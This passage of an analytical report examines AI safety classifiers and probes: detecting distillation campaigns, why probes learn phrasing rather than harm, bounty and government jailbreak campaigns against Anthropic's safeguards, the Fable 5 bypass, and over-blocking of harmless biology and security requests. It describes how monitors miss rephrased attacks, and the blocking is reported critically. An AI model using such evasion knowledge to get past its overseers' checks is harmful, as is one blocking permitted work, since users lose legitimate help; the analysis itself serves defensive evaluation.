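On a service with a million ordinary accounts as busy as the harvesting ones, a developer that acted on every account with at least 13 flags would catch about 23,000 of the harvesting accounts and 19,000 innocent ones. Raising the threshold to 17 would reduce this to about 19,000 harvesting accounts and only about 530 innocent ones. The developer needs to store only two numbers for each account, the number of exchanges and the number of flags.

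Pooling works because the expected gap between the groups grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, n, while the chance variation grows only with its square root:

gap ÷ variation = n × (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ √(n × 0.01 × 0.99)

The ratio is about 5 for 667 exchanges. If payment records linked 100 such accounts, the developer could pool their 66,700 exchanges, and the ratio would be about 52. The expected counts would be 667 and 2,001, and a threshold of 1,000 would separate them almost perfectly.

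Real campaigns spread their traffic less evenly. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February came from hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent up to about 860 exchanges per account per day. In another case, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or about 56 per account. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where three-quarters of the harvesting accounts go undetected at the same false-alarm rate.

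Distillation is also harder to detect when it is mixed with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic found this mixing in a proxy network, a service that resells access through fraudulent accounts. If half of each account's 667 exchanges were ordinary, the expected number of flags per account would fall from 20 to 13.3, and a threshold of 13 flags would catch 58% of the accounts instead of 96%.

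### When exchanges aren't independent

The calculation above assumes that the detector's results on different exchanges are independent, but automated accounts often send the same prompt with small changes. In the extreme case, the detector flags either every exchange from an account or none of them. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary exchanges and 3% of harvesting exchanges would then flag everything from 1% of ordinary accounts and 3% of harvesting accounts. No threshold on the number of flagged exchanges would separate the two groups better than checking a single exchange from each account.

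Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If every pair of flags in an account has a correlation of ρ, the account's exchanges are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 667 exchanges and a correlation of 0.05, that comes to about 19. Even a million exchanges would be worth no more than 20. A developer therefore has to measure how flags cluster in ordinary accounts before choosing a threshold.

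Repeated prompts can also expose a distillation campaign. According to Anthropic, Alibaba inserted one fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. A probe could have flagged nearly all of these requests or missed nearly all of them, depending on whether it recognised the prompt. The shared wording would also have linked the accounts without a probe.

### Comparing groups of accounts

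Dependence between accounts causes a similar problem. Students with the same homework deadline ask similar questions, and one company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. Khilar studied how much this ordinary coordination limits detection when a developer has no network or payment records to link accounts. Khilar added 50 simulated harvesting accounts to WildChat conversations. Each account sent about as many prompts as a typical user.

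Khilar's monitors use the text of prompts, not activations. A small separate language model turns each prompt into a vector. The monitors summarise each account's prompts, subtract what was normal in the preceding four weeks, and look for a group of accounts that depart from normal in the same direction. They treat the group as suspicious only if it scores higher than almost all the highest-scoring groups from past weeks.

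Khilar developed the monitors on 24 weeks of data, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. When campaigns used a set of maths problems, three versions caught them in 86% to 100% of these weekly tests, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged one account at a time had caught at most 1% in the development weeks. When harvesting accounts also sent natural prompts as cover, only one version still worked well, catching 50% to 96%.

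These results don't carry over to a large service. Harvesting accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under observation, but on a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 harvesting accounts would be 0.05%. When harvesting accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no monitor that kept false alarms near the intended rate and still caught most campaigns.

The monitors also detected groups of accounts changing topic together, which isn't always distillation. In the development weeks, harmless groups of three or ten accounts working through a maths test set off one of the monitors in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as a harvesting campaign did. A customer comparing models would look much the same to the monitor.

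Khilar gives a formula for how much such customers limit detection. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the developer allows false alarms in a fraction α, then

chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α ÷ π

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the false-alarm limit is 1%, no monitor can detect more than 10% of campaigns. The formula would also apply to a monitor that compared activations, because identical conversations produce identical activations.

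Payment and network records can partly overcome this limit. Khilar simulated this by treating 30% of a campaign's accounts as already linked by such records. Comparing those accounts' prompts with everyone else's recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. Khilar also assumed that the developer knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds, but the result suggests that conversation monitors are more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one.

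Other research does not test activations either. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) also compares batches of prompts with past traffic, using vectors from a fixed text encoder. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates defences that alter a model's outputs and leaves detecting suspicious queries to future work. Khilar lists features from the attacked model, which would include activations, as untested.

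Relayed requests are probably the hardest to detect, since real customers wrote them. The mix of many people's conversations in one account might still reveal a relay, though Khilar didn't simulate this. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers, so one developer may see only part of a campaign.

Some distillation happens entirely after the conversation with the model has ended. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. If those people were using Claude for their own work, neither their prompts nor the resulting activations would have contained any sign that the vendors would later sell the transcripts.

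## Tests with unfamiliar inputs and determined attackers

One laboratory tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most determined attackers similarly keep changing their requests until one gets through, and some of those requests will look nothing like the examples a monitor learned from. Researchers call this distribution shift, and they measure its effect by training a probe on one collection of prompts and testing it on another. Developers also pay people to attack finished systems. Anthropic's main campaigns of this kind tested whole systems, so we can't tell from them how much of the protection comes from the probe.

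### Does a probe detect harm or wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn surface patterns, not what makes a request harmful. They tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples with the widest possible gap, applied to the last token's activations at the last layer. They trained each probe on up to 500 prompts from one harmful collection and up to 500 from one harmless collection.

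On new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. The researchers then tested probes on three collections not used in their training. Each probe had been trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful collections. The ranges below cover the seven models.

| Harmful prompts used in training | AdvBench: harmful prompts caught | HarmBench: harmful prompts caught | Dolly: harmless prompts flagged |
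|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12% to 43% | 11% to 31% | 12% to 21% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.4% to 15% | 0% to 8% | 5% to 11% |

Larger models didn't help. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.4% of AdvBench, while the one on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 15%. Prompt format may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca contains instructions, so a probe could separate them by format alone and would then classify harmful instructions as harmless.

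The threshold may also explain part of the failure. Suppose the harmful prompts in a new collection all score between 0.3 and 0.4 and the harmless ones between 0.1 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would catch none of the harmful prompts, while a threshold of 0.25 would separate the two groups perfectly. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so it is unclear how much a better threshold would have helped. Fomin's probes kept an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 on held-out injection data, which suggests that a probe can still rank unfamiliar prompts fairly well. But a developer has to choose the threshold before the new attacks arrive, so good ranking doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch them.

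To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that counts words and short phrases. If "bomb" were 20 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, and "make" half as common, the program would treat a prompt containing both as 20 × 0.5 = 10 times as likely to be harmful. Its accuracy on the familiar collections ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so counting words and short phrases was enough to do well on them. This doesn't show that the probes also relied on word counts, because two detectors can reach the same answers for different reasons.

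In the next, more informative experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified these prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to change their structure as well.

| Model and source of prompts | Flagged: harmless content, original structure | Flagged: harmless content, new structure |
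|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 76% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 79% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, AdvBench | 74% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, HarmBench | 64% | 0% |

The content was harmless in both columns, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes were responding to how the prompts were phrased. The probes also responded to individual words. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, they flagged 40% to 80%, a higher false alarm rate than the 29% to 42% that Tsatsos found on a similar kind of prompt.

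However, the rewriting may not have removed all of the harmful meaning. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A language model trained on text containing misspellings may well represent "lauder" much as it represents "launder", in which case the probe was partly responding to the harmful meaning. Rephrasing could have removed these near-misses along with the original structure, so it is hard to tell whether the probe was responding to the structure or to the remaining harmful meaning.

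The probes could also classify nearly every training example correctly from phrasing and vocabulary alone, because Alpaca and Dolly are general collections with few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic, by contrast, trained its weapons probes on tens of thousands of examples, including many harmless scientific exchanges. Wang and colleagues show how badly a probe can fail after training on easy examples, but their experiments don't establish their claim that the weakness is inherent to probing.

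Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations for the failure. Probes on the first and middle layers also failed on unseen prompts, as did probes on models without instruction training. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the prompts that kept the original structure but had harmless content.

The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was safe. The three smaller models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the rewritten prompts, which fooled the probes. Asking about safety also changes what the model computes, so the activations a probe normally reads may not contain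 the information the model uses to answer.

Later work supports a more moderate version of the criticism. The cipher test by He and colleagues ruled out the possibility that their probe was matching spelling, but the probe could still have been responding to phrasing, because a model that can decode a sentence can presumably represent its grammar. Detection also depends heavily on how the input is unfamiliar. Google's cyberattack probe missed only 2% of published jailbreaks but 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives.

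### Four campaigns against Anthropic's weapons safeguards

None of those test prompts came from people trying to evade the probe being tested. Some attacks have evaded probes in research tests, including about 1.4% of the recorded attempts in Anthropic's offline weapons experiment. In Anthropic's bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems against people who could see a refusal and try again.

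They call a vulnerability "high-risk" if a single attack gets answers to at least six of eight target questions about CBRN weapons, and each of those answers is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table lists them as "serious".

| System | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
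| One external classifier judging whole exchanges | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then a probe and external classifier together | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues rank the last system as the most robust. They don't report intervals. The ones in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. Finding one vulnerability is then compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 198 gives the range in the last row, which overlaps all the others.

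Two rates may differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more useful. The first and last campaigns produced 14 serious vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and 22% of those queries were in the last campaign, against the newer system. If both systems were equally robust, the newer one would have had about three of the 14 on average, and it would have had one or none about 15% of the time. A developer would be right to prefer the newer system on this evidence, though chance could easily explain the difference.

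The evidence that adding a probe improved robustness is even weaker. The last two systems had six serious vulnerabilities between them, and if they were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the probe-based system would occur about half the time. All three later systems judge the response together with the prompt, and they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first system. If robustness had not changed, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time. The campaigns are therefore better evidence for judging whole exchanges than for adding a probe. The probe-based system costs about an eighth as much to run as the earlier cascade, so matching the cascade's robustness would still be a good result.

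The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for. For the last two systems, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers practice questions with grading guides, and raised the rewards for attacks that got more questions answered. These changes probably made attackers more effective. The organisers also stopped charging queries against a fixed credit, which may have led attackers to submit more queries and so lowered the rate per query. The guarded model changed too, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them.

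The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. The last campaign averaged about 114 queries an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours, and many of these were probably small variations on the same attempt. The researchers counted only queries from people whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone using the free access for ordinary work.

They also point out that the only serious vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other campaign. But a campaign with more discoveries has more chances to produce a quick one. If discovery times came from the same distribution for every system, a single new time would have a 5 in 6 chance of being longer than the shortest of five earlier ones.

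The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the last system depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on most questions in a field. The one serious vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to qualify. Their headline result uses a stricter standard that requires answers to all eight. Four attacks on the first system met that standard after an average of 27 hours' work, as did one attack on the second system after 100 hours.

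No attack in the bounty programme met that standard against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean bounty result is therefore a poor guide to what specialists can do, including against the system with a probe. The UK and US government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions of Anthropic's system, but the paper doesn't give their results by version.

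Attacks that get past a monitor can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that had worked against the first system. This loss of ability protects against some misuse even when the monitor fails, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a persistent attacker could find an attack that weakens the model less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

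### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic's cyber safeguards faced a more public test in June 2026. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the first stage of Fable 5's safeguards is a probe, as on Opus 5. The article also summarises the attacks that Anthropic reported at launch.

| Who attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5.4% of attempts succeeded, against 56.6% on Opus 4.8 |
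| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None succeeded |
| 10a Labs, on Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, on Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in Firefox |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Jailbreaks for single requests and multi-step actions, but no complete long attack |

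The bounty hunters found two narrow jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, while the UK institute found its first within a few hours. The institute cautioned that its tests were rushed and that the time it took doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are. Even so, the contrast is consistent with the weapons campaigns, where experts succeeded after the bounty programme had failed. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

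Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one.

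Anthropic played down the finding. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company placed the behaviour in the safety margin of probably harmless requests. Before the redeployment, Anthropic officials had told the government that the report revealed no flaw in the safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

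The government took the bypass much more seriously. According to CyberScoop, it reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Sacks thought it inconsistent for a company that stresses safety to dismiss a jailbreak as minor. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same method, but the basis for this suspicion was unclear and Anthropic disputed the claim. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) also criticized the safeguards.

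Some security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had asked her to review the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

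These positions are partly compatible. The Amazon researchers showed that the safeguards let through something Anthropic meant to block, and Anthropic showed that the output gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It remains uncertain whether the same method would have worked on harder targets. If the researchers' code contained only flaws that weaker models could find, their test could not have shown whether attackers could also use the method to reach Fable 5's unusual abilities.

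At about the same time, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator made a separate claim that he had got Fable 5 to discuss cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that he had overcome the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers, and that the outputs were either public information or had not come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A screenshot of a model answering a forbidden question doesn't by itself show that a monitor failed, because the monitor may have classified the answer as harmless or routed the request to a weaker model.

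The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. That figure applies only to this method. A classifier trained on examples of a known attack could learn their wording, as Wang and colleagues' probes seem to have done, and miss a different attack with the same aim. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

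Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the probe was at fault. The probe may have scored the Amazon researchers' requests too low to escalate them, or it may have escalated them to a second stage that let them through. The "improved safety classifier" could belong to either stage. The episode is therefore evidence about the whole cascade, and nobody outside Anthropic can use it to estimate a probe's miss rate.

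Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from informational to critical. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is normally rated informational, whatever its other scores. On this scale, a jailbreak that helped a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021, just before the flaw became public, but would be informational today, because every scanner detects it. The bypass in the Amazon report would presumably rank near the bottom, based on Anthropic's own account of that report.

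In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That finding applies only to the highest level on the scale, so there may still be jailbreaks that Anthropic would rate as high or medium.

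## How often live systems stop legitimate work

Safeguards strict enough to hinder determined attackers also block some legitimate work. Only one published study has measured how much real traffic a probe-led cascade flags. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations in shadow mode, scoring customers' exchanges without blocking any. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full cascade flagged 0.05%.

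The false-positive rate is effectively at most 0.05%, the share of all exchanges that the system flags. The true rate is probably close to that, because real attempts to get weapons information are rare. The researchers don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

Live blocking could produce a different rate from a shadow test. A blocked user may rephrase the question several times and set off more flags, or may give up and never ask later questions that the system would have flagged. A shadow test can't measure either effect.

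### Comparing the cascade with earlier systems

The paper compares the new system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported for the original constitutional classifiers. By that comparison, the new system flags less than a seventh as much. But two of the three systems without probes in the paper flagged less than the new one.

| System | Share of production traffic | Exchanges per million |
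|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers, as first reported | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers, rebuilt | 0.073% | 730 |
| One external classifier judging whole exchanges | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then a probe and external classifier together | 0.050% | 500 |

Most of the improvement on 0.38% therefore did not come from probes. The rebuilt version of the original design flagged a fifth as many exchanges, and the probe-led cascade flagged about a third fewer than the rebuilt version. The probe-led cascade still flagged 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade of two external classifiers. A developer might well accept this for an eightfold cut in running costs, or might raise the threshold to remove the difference and miss a few more attacks. The comparison supports the claim that a probe makes screening much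 cheaper without adding many false alarms, but it doesn't show that a probe reduces them.

Some of the differences may not come from the detectors, because the systems guarded different models and people's questions change from month to month. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured the rates. According to one caption, they come from the first week after each system was deployed, which doesn't match the month-long shadow test.

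### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5's safeguards cover more than weapons, and they usually send flagged requests to a weaker model. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't a false-positive rate, because it also counts sessions with requests that Anthropic meant to stop.

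For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the four classes of use that its classifiers try to tell apart.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
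| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches, studying for a certificate | Allow |

The safety margin, which stops requests that don't look clearly safe, covers much of the low-risk class and a little of the benign one.

The number of mistaken blocks depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose the classifiers block 100 requests from a company's security team: 50 for penetration testing, 30 for scanning public systems and 20 for debugging. Under Anthropic's rules, the 50 penetration-testing blocks are correct and the 20 debugging blocks are false positives. The 30 scanning blocks result from the safety margin, and Anthropic could count them as correct or as false positives. The team would call all 100 blocks mistakes because it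 has permission to test its own network.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, based on its testing. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also wanted the classifiers to fire less often on plainly defensive work. To check this, it sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did.

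This check comes closer to measuring false positives than a fallback rate does, because every session in the sample was supposed to be harmless. But it depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader mistook a disguised attack for defensive work, letting that attack through would count as an improvement. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of harmful examples as Fable 5's, which suggests that lowering the block rate didn't weaken detection much, at least on examples Anthropic had compiled itself.

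Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wide margin to account for the model's stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that both Fable models can help with routine security tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates".

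### Biology at launch

Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked to avoid a delay of weeks or months. It argues that harmful and beneficial biology can be hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

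*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by a pseudonymous outsider, gives some idea of what users encountered. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent each question separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

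| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Such refusals probably don't come from the model itself. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API without its production safeguards, the model refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

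The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. With only 15 questions per subject, the result for computer security is compatible with a true block rate as high as 22%. The tester highlights that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap this large would occur about 10% of the time if it were equally likely to block both. The tester also used only short exam questions, at one point in June, before Anthropic revised the biology classifier.

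The term "false-positive" in the test's title can also mislead. The questions were harmless, but Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology, so the classifier was mostly doing what Anthropic intended. Better training on the same rules would not have unblocked harmless questions such as a student's homework about giraffes.

The Executive Brief relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where he typed only "hello!". This is one user's report, and the cause is unclear. The classifiers also read stored memory and other background material, so something other than the greeting may have triggered the switch. Despite the article's headline, Anthropic's 5% figure covers all fallbacks, not just those triggered by greetings.

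### How the August update cut biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

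Raising the threshold would have been quicker, but the old scores would still have determined which requests were released. The invented scores below show why retraining can work better.

| Request | Score before | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection in giraffes | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Explaining a blood-test result | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Disguised request to make a virus more dangerous | 0.80 | 0.80 |

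With a threshold of 0.5, the old classifier stops all three requests. Raising the threshold to 0.78 would release the two harmless ones, but a slightly better disguise would then get the third one through. If the classifier is retrained on examples that label ordinary biology as harmless, the threshold can stay at 0.5, with the harmless requests scoring well below it and the disguised one well above.

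Retraining might also have lowered the score of the disguised request. Anthropic didn't publish a miss rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% includes harmful requests that the classifier now lets through. The word "generally" could also describe a wide range of miss rates.

With the new classifier, people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should see far fewer fallbacks, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Virologists might notice little change, because Fable 5 still sends dual-use requests to Opus 5. Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic released the classifier on its own apps and platform before releasing it on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so for a time the same question could get different treatment depending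 on where a customer had bought access.

### Flags during a benchmark run

The Opus 5 system card reports that Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls to the model during a run of FrontierBench v0.1, and Fable 5's flagged 42%. The benchmark consists of 74 difficult tasks that a model carries out from a command line, with an emphasis on science and engineering. Anthropic gave Opus 5 five attempts at each task. When a classifier flagged a call, Opus 4.8 took over.

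| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts affected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None | None | 37.5% |

Nobody was trying to misuse the models here, so the flags are close to false alarms. They are a poor guide to everyday use, because few customers work on problems like these. GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of flags doesn't show that OpenAI has the better detector, because a system that never flagged anything would have done equally well on this test.

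The gap between the two Claude models reflects more than their different cyber classifiers. FrontierBench includes computational biology and GPU performance work. Fable 5 has classifiers for dual-use biology and some kinds of AI chip programming, while Opus 5 has no fallback for either. Anthropic doesn't break the flags down by category. It ran the test before the August update, so Fable 5's rate would probably be lower now.

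Fable 5's flags were heavily clustered, as flags in long agent runs tend to be. Flagged calls made up 42% of all calls but occurred in only 26% of attempts, so those attempts must have contained, on average, at least 1.6 times as many calls as the average attempt.

The fallbacks also lowered Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 alone averaged 18.7%. If the affected attempts had scored no better than that, the unaffected ones would have averaged about 39%, putting Fable 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol instead of below it. This estimate is rough because the affected tasks may have been unusually hard or easy, and Fable 5 did part of the work on some of them.

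Independent evaluators had the same difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that a flagged prompt sent through the API produced a refusal unless the evaluator had set up a fallback. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. The article also states that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. That can't be literally true of the cyber safeguards, because a probe can score a prompt only after the model has started processing it.

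### False alarms by category

In September 2026 Anthropic said, in an explanation of its billing, that its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development. Anthropic charges for requests refused in these three categories, even when the model hasn't written anything yet, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for such early refusals in other categories, including cybersecurity. The policy suggests that Anthropic has some confidence in the ranking, since customers would object to being charged for legitimate requests that were refused.

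Anthropic gives no rates with the ranking, and a low rate may partly reflect what it counts as an error. A vaccine researcher whose virology question goes to a weaker model is doing legitimate work, but the classifier is supposed to flag dual-use virology, so Anthropic would presumably count the flag as correct. Anthropic also blocks a wide range of cybersecurity requests that it would rather allow, which may be why cybersecurity compares badly.

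An average over all traffic can also hide heavy blocking of a few customers. Anthropic expected its safeguards on frontier model development to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a quote in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. About 30% of those organisations' requests would be affected if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average. Until Anthropic switched to visible fallbacks, these safeguards limited the model's usefulness without any notice to the user, so a count of fallbacks would have missed the affected requests.

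Little is known about how many of these errors come from a probe. Anthropic hasn't published the escalation rate for Fable 5 or Opus 5, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage of the models' cyber safeguards needs improving. For biology, distillation and frontier model development, it isn't clear whether the safeguards use a probe at all.

The launch announcement doesn't make clear whether the classifiers are probes. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic describing them as "separate AI systems", which sounds more like external classifiers. But the same description also covers the cyber safeguards, whose first stage is a probe.

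### Access for verified professionals

A better classifier can't help much when a legitimate request and a harmful one are identical. Anthropic addresses this with verification programmes that check who is asking. Members of the Cyber Verification Program face fewer blocks when they use Opus 5 for bug bounty work or to research and confirm vulnerabilities. Business customers can also apply to have the restrictions on penetration testing removed. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards for their internal research.

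These programmes can also lower the published fallback rates without any change to the classifiers. Suppose a service raises 1,000 false alarms a day and 600 of them fall on security professionals. If half of those professionals join a programme that exempts them, the total drops to 700, and everyone else is treated as before. A developer that wants to show its classifier has improved would therefore have to report the rate for unverified users separately.

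Verification also makes safety depend partly on account security, because an intruder who took over a verified researcher's account would face fewer blocks than an ordinary user. The developer therefore has to protect these accounts and keep monitoring their use.

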